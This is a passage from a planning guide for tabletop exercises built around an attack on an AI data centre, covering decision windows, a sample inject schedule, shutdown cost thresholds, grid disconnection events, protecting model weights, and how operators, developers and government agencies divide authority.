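This is a reason for scenario writers to introduce a second failure before the players have sorted out the first, because any competent team can work around a frozen camera if nothing else is wrong. It's also good evidence that injects need only describe effects. If specialists can test a nuclear plant's defences by assuming that the cameras have failed, a tabletop about a data centre doesn't need to explain how someone made them fail. Leaving out the explanation keeps dangerous detail out of the exercise documents and stops the technical players from spending the session on whether the method would work.

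### Making decision windows short

Careful professionals will keep asking for more information if they have no deadline. The writer therefore needs to set decision windows, meaning the time players have to decide before events remove the choice or a default outcome takes effect.

The simplest way to set a deadline is to put a timer on the wall. The limit should come from something in the story, such as how long the batteries last or when a newspaper goes to press, because players resent a deadline that exists only for the facilitator's convenience. Players should also know what counts as a decision. A good rule is that one named person has to say what they want done and who will do it, so "We should probably look into the cooling" doesn't count. If nobody has made a decision when the timer runs out, the facilitator reads out the default outcome.

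The default is what happens if nobody decides. *Cybersecurity Scenarios* (2026), a Sandia collection for reactors with digital controls, points out that failing to respond can make conditions at a plant worse, just as responding can. The same is true in a data centre, where chips that nobody shuts down will overheat and shut themselves down. The best defaults are events that would really happen, either through physics or because someone outside the room follows their own procedure, as the fire department did in the UAE. Players will argue with the script if the default looks like a punishment.

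Some defaults should be harmless, or even the right answer. If inaction always ends badly, players quickly learn to act on every inject, which is a poor habit to take into a real crisis. Because waiting can be the right decision, note-takers should distinguish a group that chose to wait from one that was still talking when time ran out, which is a problem even though the outcome in the scenario is the same.

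Incomplete and conflicting injects make a window feel shorter. One player's inject can leave out a fact that another player holds, or a technician can report a different temperature from the one on the screen. Two or three such conflicts are enough for an afternoon. With more, players will stop believing anything they hear, including the facts the writer needs them to believe.

### Three minutes at Fort Bragg

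The US Army used a very short window at its first Defense Critical Infrastructure Summit, held at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 14 May 2026. The XVIII Airborne Corps, which is based there, must be able to send units anywhere in the world within 18 hours of notice. In the scenario, it had to deploy while several things went wrong at once. Drones carrying explosives attacked commercial electricity stations on the base. Hackers got into a nearby water treatment plant, and soldiers caught *E. coli* infections from the water. A municipal worker clearing debris accidentally cut a fibre-optic line needed for crisis communication (DefenseScoop, *Facing growing threats, Army hosts Defense Critical Infrastructure summit*, 2026).

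The Army invited 14 outside partners, according to Breaking Defense's *First Defense Critical Infrastructure summit aims to develop repeatable playbook* (2026). The U.S. Army (2026) counted more than two dozen senior leaders from organisations including CISA, the communications and aviation regulators, the Energy and Justice departments, the utility Duke Energy, and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. *Secretary of the Army hosts Defense Critical Infrastructure Summit at Fort Bragg* (Northrup, 2026) describes a closed-door discussion in which the corps's commander presented the base as a case study.

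The players had to say what they would do with their existing powers and capabilities, which other organisations they depended on, and what stopped them from acting sooner or working together more closely. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said that such barriers could be legal, regulatory, financial or policy-related. The question about barriers is also worth asking in an exercise for a cluster, because an operator may know what to do and have the authority to do it, but be prevented by a clause in a customer's contract.

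Breaking Defense reports that the planners gave participants only three minutes to respond, to see how current relationships, authorities and structures would work. It doesn't say whether each organisation got three minutes or the whole room shared them. If each of the 14 partners had three minutes in turn, a round would have taken 42 minutes.

Three minutes gives players time to say only what they already know. A utility executive who doesn't know whom to call at the base won't have time to find out. This makes the format good for exposing missing relationships and unclear authority, but poor for judging whether a decision was wise, since players have no time to weigh the options. The results also depend on who is playing. An agency head may take part in the exercise, but a duty officer would more likely handle a real emergency at 3 a.m.

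The scenario had two other features worth copying. First, every failure threatened the same 18-hour deployment, so the water problem mattered even to people who had come to discuss drones. For a cluster, the equivalent might be the newest checkpoint, which a fire, a power cut or an intruder could each make inaccessible. Second, the fibre cut was an accident. Players who assume that every failure in a scenario is deliberate will blame the attackers, and the planners can see how long it takes anyone to ask whether the cut was an attack.

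How well the participants did is not public. Pugh wrote down 19 lessons to share with other agencies but gave reporters none of them. The Army planned a playbook for base commanders without a cyber background. W. Jordan Gillis, the assistant secretary responsible for installations, wanted the next scenarios to cover attacks on several bases at once. Myers (2026) reports in *New guide lays out how Army installations can coordinate with local agencies* that a guide appeared in November, after the Army's second summit.

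gHale (2026), in *Guide to Boost Relationships Between Military, Public*, describes what seems to be the same guide, which CISA produced with the Army. It covers preparation and is not meant as a playbook for responding to incidents. Its five steps are to identify the people involved, map who depends on what, build relationships, write plans and then exercise them. The second step is useful to a scenario writer too, since a map of dependencies and single points of failure is more or less a list of places where a physical and a cyber incident could meet.

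### A schedule for a fictional campus

Planners can adapt the following example schedule. The campus uses 1,000 megawatts and has 500,000 AI chips, or two kilowatts per chip including its share of cooling and other power uses. The session lasts 240 minutes, and play is divided into turns that each cover one stretch of scenario time.

| Block | Minutes on the wall clock | Scenario time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
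| Briefing | 0 to 20 | None | None |
| Turn 1 | 20 to 80 | Hours 0 to 2 | 2 times real time |
| Turn 2 | 80 to 140 | Hours 2 to 24 | 22 times real time |
| Turn 3 | 140 to 200 | Days 2 and 3 (hours 24 to 72) | 48 times real time |
| Debrief | 200 to 240 | None | None |

Each turn's speed is the scenario time it covers divided by the hour it lasts. A decision that people would really have 16 minutes to make gets eight minutes in turn 1 but only 20 seconds in turn 3. Urgent decisions therefore belong at the start, and later turns should hold decisions that people would really have several hours to make.

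Players receive the following facts in the briefing. It is 1 a.m. on a Saturday. One company operates the campus and another, the AI developer, rents all of it. Each of the two power lines feeds two halls. Halls 1 and 2 serve customers, and halls 3 and 4 are training a new model. The generators can run the cooling and the control systems but not the chips. The newest checkpoint is 40 minutes old and is stored in a room beside hall 2, while the newest copy outside the campus is six days old.

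The facilitators also have an account of what really happened. One group damaged a substation and tampered with the control systems. The large data transfer in the fourth inject is the developer's own emergency backup. It started automatically when halls 3 and 4 lost power, and the data is going to a reserve site the developer rented last month. The people who later claim responsibility for the attack had no part in it and do not have the model weights.

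| Wall clock (scenario time) | Who receives it | What they learn | Decision it forces | Default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0:00) | Site manager, electric utility | There is a loud bang and smoke at one substation; halls 3 and 4 go dark | Who is in charge, and may staff move around the site? | Technicians walk towards the smoke to inspect the damage |
| 28 (0:16) | Security chief | Guards find a hole in the fence, but the camera there shows no damage | Search on foot or protect the hall doors? | All the guards gather at the fence |
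| 36 (0:32) | Site manager | The screen shows a normal temperature in hall 2; a technician phones to say it is far too hot | Shut down hall 2 because of one phone call? | The chips shut themselves down at 0:48 and customers lose service without warning |
| 44 (0:48) | AI developer | A huge amount of data is leaving the storage room for an unfamiliar address | Block the transfer? | The transfer continues and will finish at 1:30 |
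| 52 (1:04) | Police and fire | The fire commander wants all power off, including the generators | What has to happen first, and who asks for more time? | The commander cuts the power at 1:20 |
| 85 (3:50) | Electric utility, grid operator | The undamaged line can carry power again at hour 8 if someone accepts by 7:30 | Who accepts, and what needs checking first? | The offer lapses; the next one is for hour 30 |
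| 100 (9:20) | Federal investigators | Camera images and temperature records did not change at all in the hour before the bang | Keep the control computers as evidence, or rebuild them so that cooling can restart? | A contractor starts wiping them at 13:00 |
| 115 (14:50) | National cyber agency | Two other operators report temperature readings that never change | Warn the whole sector before anyone has confirmed a link? | A news site publishes the story at 18:30 |
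| 150 (hour 32) | Communications, national security staff | An unknown group claims the attack and says it has the weights, but offers no proof | What to say in public, and who says it? | A minister repeats the claim to reporters at hour 40 |
| 165 (hour 44) | Site manager, AI developer, cloud customers | Customers will start leaving on Monday at 9 a.m. (hour 56) unless they get a restart date | Restart halls 1 and 2 before the security checks are finished? | The halls stay dark and customers leave |

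The decision windows are eight minutes each in turn 1, ten minutes each for the next four injects and 15 for the last. Together they take up 95 of the 180 minutes of play, leaving the rest for consequences, phone calls between players and the arguments the exercise is meant to prompt. Most injects go to one or two seats, which can settle them without the whole room. Only three or four deserve a general discussion, probably the data transfer, the fire commander's demand, the control computers and the restart. The legal seat gets no inject of its own, but the warning to other operators and the public statement should both prompt someone to consult the lawyer.

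The fourth and fifth injects show how the coupling works. The correct response is to let the transfer run, because it is copying the newest checkpoint to safety. A player who asks the developer's infrastructure team about the address gets the answer six minutes later, just before the fire commander announces a plan to cut the power ten scenario minutes before the copy finishes. If the developer has learned what the transfer is and tells the site manager, someone can ask the commander for ten more minutes and explain why. The commander may still refuse, since protecting lives takes priority over saving a checkpoint. A group that blocked the transfer has no reason to ask for more time, and its newest checkpoint stays in a building without power.

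The power is off at hour 2 whatever the players do. Their choices affect what they have saved by then, but they can't prevent the blackout. If they could, the facilitators would need two versions of everything that follows. Most scenarios need a few points like this where the branches meet again. The last inject does need a second version for groups that have already restarted the halls, in which customers are back online and investigators want the halls stopped.

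A second group could play the same schedule with an earlier start, in which the security chief hears about an odd login on Friday afternoon. Comparing the two sessions would give some idea of how much a day's warning helps, although two sessions with different people can't prove much.

### What compression hides

Players talk at normal speed while the scenario clock runs faster, so a five-minute conversation takes up ten minutes of scenario time in turn 1, an hour and 50 minutes in turn 2 and four hours in turn 3. Fort Bragg's three minutes would become almost two and a half hours in turn 3. Nobody should therefore report that the players "took eight hours" to agree on a public statement when they talked for ten minutes in turn 3. Some facilitators may prefer to stop the scenario clock during each discussion and jump ahead afterwards. The speeds in the schedule then become averages, and players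 no longer lose hours of scenario time to short delays.

The schedule tests judgement under pressure only in people who slept the night before. A real 72-hour response would span six 12-hour shifts. The site manager who hears the bang at 1 a.m. on Saturday should be in bed long before the investigators make their discovery at 10:20, and the replacement will know only what the manager wrote down or remembered to say. In the exercise, the same player stays in the role throughout and remembers everything since the start. This probably makes the later turns look better than a real response would.

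Planners can put a shift handover back into the exercise. At the end of turn 1, the site manager and the security chief could each write a half-page handover and leave the room, and their deputies would take over with only those notes to work from. This needs two extra players and about five minutes, and it may well be the most realistic part of the afternoon. Fatigue is harder to reproduce. An organiser shouldn't keep people awake for two days, but can ask at hour 20 of the scenario who has been on duty since the beginning and who is supposed to relieve them. The operator needs a roster if nobody knows.

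Evidence is slow to arrive too, and facilitators are tempted to deliver it early because the story stalls without it. At the speed of turn 2, a laboratory test that takes 12 hours should take about 33 minutes to come back, and an analysis that takes three weeks should not come back before the exercise ends. A list on the wall of what players have asked for, with the scenario hour at which each answer will arrive, holds everyone to these delays. Players then have to make the last decisions with several answers still missing, as they would in a real incident.

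A live exercise can include some of what a tabletop leaves out, such as real delays, because people have to walk to the door and look at the screen. Sandia Lab News describes one with a team from a Canadian nuclear power plant, in which a simulated physical intrusion followed a mock cyberattack. Sandia had written software to imitate an attack on the site's central alarm station. The exercise ended a two-year project involving three laboratories. An operator with less time could instead split the schedule, playing turn 1 on a Saturday night with whoever is on shift and the other two turns the following week with their managers, who would start with only the night shift's notes.

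## Decisions for the operator and the AI developer in the first hours

The staff on shift that night will face about nine decisions, several of them before a senior manager is online. The table lists them in the order they usually arise, although the last one starts with the call to the fire brigade in the first minute. The middle column is a starting point, and planners should check it against the site's contracts and emergency plan.

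| Decision | Who should have authority | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people | Site manager, until the fire commander arrives | Someone is missing at the roll call, or staff go back in without permission |
| Believe the sensors or not | Shift engineer | Chips shut themselves down while the screen shows a normal temperature |
| Keep running, slow down or shut down | Operator for the building, AI developer for the computing | Hardware overheats, or halls stay dark for a day while checks find nothing |
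| Cut network links | Operator's security chief, after one call to the developer | Data keeps leaving, or engineers elsewhere lose sight of the cooling |
| Secure the model weights | AI developer | The only copy is in a burning building, or a stolen copy appears months later |
| Save or discard the latest checkpoint | AI developer | The resumed run misbehaves, or days of good work disappear |
| Move customers to other sites | AI developer, and each customer for its own systems | The second site overloads or has the same intruder |
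| Preserve evidence while restoring service | Operator and developer, with federal investigators | Investigators find wiped machines, or customers wait for machines nobody is examining |
| Call outside help | Site manager for emergencies, a named executive for the rest | The grid operator learns of the shutdown from its own meters |

### How much time the building allows

When grid voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) immediately switches the machines to batteries. The batteries have to last only until the voltage recovers or a generator starts, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, in which NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reviews a 2024 incident. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries, and the diesel engine has to take over before the wheel runs down.

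How long backup power lasts depends on the site. Utilities generally have no access to a data centre's battery status, UPS settings or generator availability, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026), so the site manager has to bring the numbers. If they don't have them, a scenario writer could assume 5 to 15 minutes of battery and one to three days of fuel. These rules of thumb are good enough for a fictional campus but not for a real emergency plan.

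If the generators can't power the chips, as on the fictional campus, the batteries are useful mainly for an orderly shutdown. The developer needs to know whether the batteries last long enough to save a checkpoint.

When a data centre is running on diesel generators, a police cordon that turns away fuel tankers could stop its cooling. The generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running 100 megawatts of cooling and controls takes about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 tankers of 30,000 litres each.

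Overheating leaves the least time to decide. Nearly all the electricity a hall uses turns into heat, and if the cooling plant stops, the water already in the pipes and tanks has to absorb it. In a hall drawing 250 megawatts, one minute of heat warms about 360 tonnes of water by 10°C. Ten minutes would take 3,600 tonnes, nearly one and a half Olympic swimming pools. A site with less water than that has only a few minutes at full power, and less still if its pumps have also failed. Running the chips at a fifth of their power makes the same water last five times as long, which is a good reason to slow them down before deciding whether to stop them.

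### People first, then the sensors

The site manager can evacuate the whole campus or only the damaged part. A full evacuation is safer if there might be a second explosion. But it leaves nobody to close a valve or read a thermometer, and the intruder may have tampered with the remote controls. A small crew in a building well away from the damage is a reasonable compromise if the manager has a way to get them out. The manager shouldn't need permission from anyone, including the developer, to evacuate. Once the fire commander arrives, the commander decides who goes back in.

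The electronic door records may be wrong too, so someone has to count people by hand, including contractors. Site staff also have to tell fire and repair crews which generators and batteries are running, because a line may still be live after the utility has switched it off. The utility Dominion found that one data centre fed electricity back into a damaged line three times during a fault in Virginia in July 2026 (presented alongside Wharton, 2026, in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*).

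The shift engineer then has to decide which readings to believe. If nobody can safely take a thermometer into the hall, the engineer can check the readings against the utility's meter, which measures the total power entering the campus and doesn't depend on the building's control systems. The screen is wrong if it shows four halls at full power while the meter shows half that.

If there is no time to check which temperature reading is right, it usually makes sense to act on the higher one. Pausing one hall of 125,000 chips for an hour costs $375,000 at $3 per chip-hour, while overheating could damage chips that take months to replace. However, an attacker who only wants to stop the work can do so repeatedly by faking a high temperature. After two false alarms, an engineer should send someone with a thermometer before stopping the hall a third time, unless the chips' own sensors also read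 high.

### Keep running, slow down or shut down

Continuing to run keeps customers online and avoids alerting an intruder, which investigators sometimes prefer, but it also gives the intruder more time. Slowing down reduces heat and fuel use but does nothing to stop theft. Shutting down stops most kinds of damage from getting worse, but it takes the service offline and loses any evidence in the machines' memory.

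The operator can shut down some halls and keep others running. It's usually better to stop training first and keep the customers' halls running for as long as the building is safe, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint, but a hospital can't make up the hours it spends without a service. To do this, the operator needs a paper list from the developer, made before the crisis, of what each hall is doing.

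The grid operator can also force this decision. ReliabilityFirst reports that during a heatwave on 2 July 2026, PJM, which runs the largest US grid, warned large customers that they might have to be ready to switch to backup generation within 15 minutes. PJM never gave the order. Fifteen minutes is a realistic time limit for this decision in an exercise, and a developer whose campus can't run its chips on generators would have to spend that time stopping the chips.

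### Why an emergency shutdown is a grid event

Switching off a large campus affects others on the grid. Power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use, so if a thousand megawatts of demand suddenly disappears, they are producing too much and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

Large groups of data centres have already dropped off the grid by accident. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load left the grid. NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it. Many of the data centres were set to switch to backup power after a number of dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts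 left at the third dip and didn't come back for hours. NERC counted two more losses above 1,000 megawatts during 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

The largest so far came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. PJM says that about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of its total load, switched to backup generation after a line failed in northern Virginia. The first wave, of 2,970 megawatts, raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to switch about a minute later. (The waves add up to more than the total, possibly because some sites had already returned.) Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The customers returned within half an hour, and there was no serious harm to the grid.

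POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by an AWS power engineer writing in a personal capacity, describes each transfer to batteries as a clean success for the site, because the equipment did what its owner had set it to do. Staff inside the buildings probably thought the morning had gone well, but power stations had to adjust to the drop in demand.

Scenario writers can include a second wave of outages, because if one campus stops abruptly, its neighbours may drop off the grid a minute later without being attacked. To a national cyber agency, three campuses going dark within two minutes would look very much like a coordinated campaign. The cause of a massive disconnection on the largest US grid was still unknown on the evening of 22 July, McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*. Two weeks later, Dominion's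 preliminary finding was that a cable had pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat.

NERC issued an alert about these losses on 4 May 2026, at the highest of its three levels, because the drops happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses" (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions. In the last, which is the most useful for an exercise, NERC asks grid operators to set up direct communication with data centres and to send them instructions in an emergency. But NERC sent the alert only to grid companies, which face no penalty for ignoring it, and not to data centres, which it did not yet register.

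In September PJM proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected through ordinary faults, and its executive David Souder called the current behaviour "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. Wharton did not expect NERC's minimum requirements for staying connected until 2027. Rules about automatic disconnection would not prevent a frightened site manager from pressing the emergency stop.

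The site manager should call the grid operator before a deliberate shutdown and reduce the load in steps over several minutes. If people are in danger or the hall is about to overheat, the manager should cut the power immediately and call afterwards. In a good inject, the grid operator calls the campus and asks for a ten-minute delay while the engineer watches the temperature rise. Players also need to plan how to bring the load back. NERC warns that a large load returning without a controlled ramp can also disturb the grid, so the four halls should never all restart at once.

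### What a day's shutdown costs

A simple calculation helps players decide whether to stop because of a suspected intruder. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose an hour on each of the fictional campus's 500,000 chips is worth $3. Stopping everything for 24 hours costs 500,000 × 24 × $3 = $36 million. Suppose an undetected compromise would cost $1 billion. Stopping then pays if

probability of compromise × $1 billion > $36 million,

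which means a probability above 3.6 per cent.

Lost training work adds little to the cost of a shutdown. If the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a stop at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average. Even if every chip is training, that loss is 500,000 chips × 0.25 hours × $3 per chip-hour = $375,000, about 1 per cent of the cost of the idle day. An orderly stop with a final checkpoint loses less.

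A manager who stops at this threshold, when the chance of an intruder is exactly 3.6 per cent, will find no intruder about 27 times out of 28. Stopping can be the right decision each time, even though it will nearly always look foolish afterwards. If the company judges managers by how often they were right about the intruder, they will wait too long.

The threshold also depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to miss:

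| Change to the assumptions | Stop if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| A one-hour pause is enough to find the intruder | 0.15% |
| Stopping prevents only half of the loss | 7.2% |
| The checks take three days | 10.8% |
| The checks take three days and stopping prevents half of the loss | 21.6% |
| The outage costs other people $200 million | 23.6% |
| The developer also abandons six days of training on all the chips | 25.2% |

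The most doubtful assumption is that a shutdown prevents the loss. If attackers have already stolen the weights, a shutdown saves none of their value, though it might still protect the next model or the building. Players should therefore say exactly what they expect the shutdown to prevent, since nobody can put a monetary value on "being safe".

The one-hour pause in the table will rarely be long enough to find a careful intruder, but it can be long enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether a large transfer is the developer's own backup. A sensible group might pause for an hour, at a cost of $1.5 million, and then use the answer to decide again. It would need a new reason for each further hour.

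The $3 price for chip rental leaves out harm to people who depend on the service. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) notes that data centres support critical applications at banks and in health care. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent scans, the relevant harm from a shutdown is delayed treatment, which should be considered separately from the rental price. But keeping a tampered model running could also harm patients by giving the hospital wrong results that nobody questions, which may be worse than no results. The practical course is to ask which users have no fallback, warn them first, and keep a small, carefully checked part of the service running for them if possible.

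Nobody in the room will know the probability to within a few percentage points. The facilitator can ask each player to write down an estimate before the discussion. If the estimates range from 10 to 50 per cent, stopping is the right choice in the base case whichever estimate is correct, and the group can debate the assumptions instead. If they range from 1 to 10 per cent, the players need more information, and the facilitator can ask what they could learn in the next hour.

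### Network links, weights and the checkpoint

Cutting every link to the outside stops a data theft in progress and shuts out a remote intruder. It also cuts off customers, the engineers who monitor the cooling from another city, and any backup that is under way. It's usually better to disconnect the control systems first, since customers don't use them, and then block large unexplained outgoing transfers. The security chief needs authority to do both without a meeting. They should call the developer first but set a limit on how long they wait, because the developer may not answer at night.

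Cutting only the customers' connection may not be enough to stop model weights from being stolen. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 security experts, points out that weights could also leave through the separate network that staff use to manage the machines. Before a crisis, someone should list every link and what would stop working if it were cut, including any phones that share the same cable.

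The size of frontier model weights gives the defenders some time. IAPS notes that the weights run to terabytes, so a thief can't memorise them and will struggle to move them unnoticed. Players can calculate how long they have to decide. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second, and about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second. If the security team notices the transfer halfway through, it has about 13 minutes left at the faster speed.

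The developer has three main ways to protect the weights at the site. It can copy them elsewhere, which guards against fire but creates another copy to defend. It can withdraw the encryption keys, which makes the stored files unreadable to an intruder but stops the service and may not protect a copy already loaded in the chips' memory. Or it can erase the local copy, which is sensible only if it has another copy that it trusts. When fire and an intruder are both a risk, the developer might copy the weights first and then withdraw the keys. The guards should let no disk leave the campus without the developer's approval, even if the person carrying it is a developer employee with a plausible reason.

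A wrong choice about fire is obvious by morning, but one about theft may never be discovered, or only when someone else offers a suspiciously similar model. Note-takers should record the players' reasons, because the scenario can't show players whether they were right.

Storage is cheap compared with training, so there is seldom a good reason to delete the latest checkpoint, though players often argue about it. The developer can save it, mark it as suspect and keep it away from the trusted copies. Choosing which checkpoint to resume from is harder. If an intruder might have altered the newest one, the developer may have to go back to the last copy the intruder couldn't have reached. If that copy is six days old and all 500,000 chips were training, the developer would repeat $216 million of work, 576 times the $375,000 in the simple calculation. If only half the chips were training, the figure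 would be $108 million.

Testing the suspect checkpoint could save most of that. The developer might compare it with a record made when the run saved it, or retrain a short stretch from an older copy and see whether the results match. Exercise planners should ask participants who can do this, how long it takes and whether the record was stored somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. If nobody knows, the 30-minute checkpoints protect the run much less than they seem to.

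### Customers, evidence and outside help

Moving customers to another site restores the service fastest, provided the site has spare chips and a copy of the model. But an intruder with stolen staff passwords may be able to get into that site too. The developer should change the passwords and check the second site before sending traffic there, which could take hours, and customers will complain throughout. Users without a fallback should be moved first, even if others pay more. The second site should be on a different part of the grid, or the next fault could cut power to both.

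The operator can set aside a small group of affected machines, copy their memory before cutting the power, and rebuild the rest, since it can't seal off half a million chips for a month to preserve evidence. Rebuilding most of the machines speeds up recovery but risks destroying a crucial piece of evidence. Federal investigators should help choose which machines to set aside, but someone else has to choose if they can't arrive for six hours.

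Some evidence is outside the building. As one of its seven actions, NERC wants transmission companies to install devices that record how computing sites behave electrically during a disturbance. Such a recorder could show whether the voltage dipped before or after the hall lost power, and an intruder in the building's control systems probably couldn't alter its data. The utility's player should know whether the site has one and how soon someone could read it.

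Companies may delay calling for help with the cyber attack because they fear publicity or worry that investigators will take machines they need. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. That decision might have been right, but it depended on identifying the attacker, which is one of the things a company is least able to do in the first hours. An agency that has seen the same signs elsewhere may know more. It's safer to base the decision to call on what has happened, and legal reporting deadlines may require the company to report it anyway.

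### When the operator and the developer are different companies

The two companies can disagree about a shutdown even if they accept the same facts. Suppose the contract suspends the developer's payments while the chips are off, so the operator bears the whole $36 million cost of a shutdown. If the weights are stolen, the operator expects to pay $100 million in damages and the developer bears the rest of the $1 billion loss. The operator then gains from a shutdown only if the chance of theft is above 36 per cent. The developer, which pays nothing for idle chips, might want to stop at the first suspicious log entry. Different payment terms could reverse their positions, so the lawyers should bring the contract to the exercise.

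The operator and the AI developer each hold information that the other needs, but they may hesitate to share it because door records can cover other tenants and training logs contain trade secrets. If they agreed in advance on a short list of what each must tell the other in an emergency, they would not have to argue about it during the incident.

The new grid rules may not settle who is in charge. NERC's draft definitions, as shown in Wharton's slides, cover a "Computational Load Owner", which owns and maintains the site, and a "Computational Load Operator", which operates it. Only sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection would have to register. A developer that rents the chips would seem to fit neither definition, although it can change the site's demand faster than anyone else. Idaho National Laboratory describes power swings of tens of megawatts within seconds as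 training chips alternate between computing and exchanging data. The grid operator would phone the site's operator, which would then have to phone the developer to get the training run paused.

One workable arrangement is to let either company stop the computing alone but require both to agree before it restarts, because a mistaken stop costs $1.5 million an hour in the example, while a restart with the intruder still inside could cost $1 billion. The right to stop alone needs a limit, since an overcautious company can impose a very large bill on the other. Two named executives could take over the decision after four hours, when the stop has cost $6 million. The contract also has to cover what happens if they still disagree, and an exercise can check whether it does.

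## Decisions for government in the first hours and days

While the site manager accounts for people and the developer looks for a safe copy of its checkpoint, officials mostly have to make decisions about matters outside the site. The table lists these decisions in roughly the order they arise. It doesn't include how to respond to a suspected attacker, because that depends on attribution (a judgement about who or what caused the attack), which usually takes longer.

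| Decision | When it becomes urgent | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a crime, an accident or a national crisis? | First hour | Police, fire and cyber teams each follow their own plan, and nobody wakes a minister |
| Which agency leads? | First hours | Two agencies give the operator different instructions, or each waits for the other |
| Who may act against drones over the site? | Before the next drone arrives | Guards film it |
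| Warn or guard other sites? | When a second site reports something odd | Other operators learn about it from a news site |
| Who gets scarce computing capacity? | First day | Whoever pays most or calls first |
| What to tell the public? | First hour for neighbours, later for everyone else | Rumours and unproven claims fill the gap |
| When to involve allies? | When foreign customers or similar sites abroad are at risk | Allies find out from the press |

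### Crime, accident or national crisis

The label determines who takes charge. After an accident, the operator and its insurer can start clearing the site fairly soon. At a crime scene, the police control access, and collecting evidence takes priority over repairs. A national crisis brings in ministers and possibly the armed forces. Officials don't have to pick a single label, because one fire can be both a crime and a national crisis. But somebody has to tell the technicians to treat the building as a crime scene before they start tidying up.

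Officials tend to classify cyberattacks as familiar kinds of events. In a study reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), researchers noted that the United States had treated most past cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes. They put senior experts in a mock cabinet-level meeting about a large, deadly cyberattack to see whether deaths would lead the players to consider stronger responses, even military ones. The researchers expected the players to have trouble defining a "proportional" response.

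The most relevant evidence on labelling comes from three exercises that RAND's European arm developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The players were senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 in each session acting as cabinet members over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn added a competitor's model that was just as capable but had few safeguards. It was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the leverage it had held in the first turn.

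The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not independently test FlowGPT, so they relied on its developer's account of the risks, which might have been biased. The state had publicly funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The priorities that participants identified afterwards included escalation thresholds agreed in advance and a regular flow of information from developers to government.

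The scenario did not include an attack on a data centre, so it provides no evidence about fires, power cuts or guards. Officials would probably spend less time arguing over whether there is a crisis after an explosion than during a gradual rise in cybercrime. The finding that officials depend on the developer applies much better to a data centre attack. They can see smoke and ask the utility for meter readings, but they need the developer to tell them whether the weights have left the site, and it has commercial reasons to sound calm. RAND's participants thought public funding and procurement could give governments leverage over developers. A government that buys services from a developer could require it by contract to report the state of its weights within an hour of an emergency. The open-weight turn is also relevant because thieves who publish stolen weights would leave officials in much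 the same position.

Good thresholds use facts that people can observe before anyone knows the cause. The following set is an illustration for the fictional campus:

| Level | Trigger | What it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Local emergency | Fire, explosion or loss of power at one site | Fire service and police lead; the operator informs the national cyber agency |
| National coordination | Physical damage plus an unexplained fault in the same site's cameras, locks or temperature readings | Duty officers from the police, the cyber agency and the grid operator join one call within 30 minutes |
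| National crisis | Damage, false readings or unexplained power loss at two sites within 24 hours, or good evidence that weights have left | Ministers meet within two hours |

On the fictional campus, the players would reach the middle level after 16 minutes, when the guards find a hole in the fence that the camera doesn't show. They would reach the top level at 14:50, when two other operators report temperature readings that never change. In March 2026, the two-site trigger would have fired when the trouble began in Bahrain, more than 18 hours before AWS publicly mentioned drones.

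The threshold would probably also have triggered a meeting of ministers on 22 July 2026, when a badly tightened bolt caused a cable fault in Virginia that pushed many data centres onto backup power. Large groups of data centres have dropped off the grid by accident several times since 2024, so a country with these thresholds should expect an occasional false alarm. That seems tolerable if the threshold only starts a meeting and nobody treats the meeting as proof of an attack. Officials also need a rule for standing down, or they'll hesitate to convene the next meeting.

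Planners should ask the cyber agency's player to bring the agency's own criteria. CISA has internal guidance on what its staff should tell senior officials about serious threats, including how ready the country and the agency are for them, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*.

### Which agency leads

In the US, the FBI investigates a cyberattack, CISA helps the victim protect and restore its systems, and the fire commander controls the burning building. The question of who leads is therefore mostly about who coordinates the others, which is disputed for data centres.

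On 29 April 2026, a House cybersecurity subcommittee discussed which federal agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre. Its chair, Andy Ogles, said that the current framework doesn't make this clear, as reported in CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, argues that no agency has the job, because data centres aren't among the critical infrastructure sectors that the government formally recognises.

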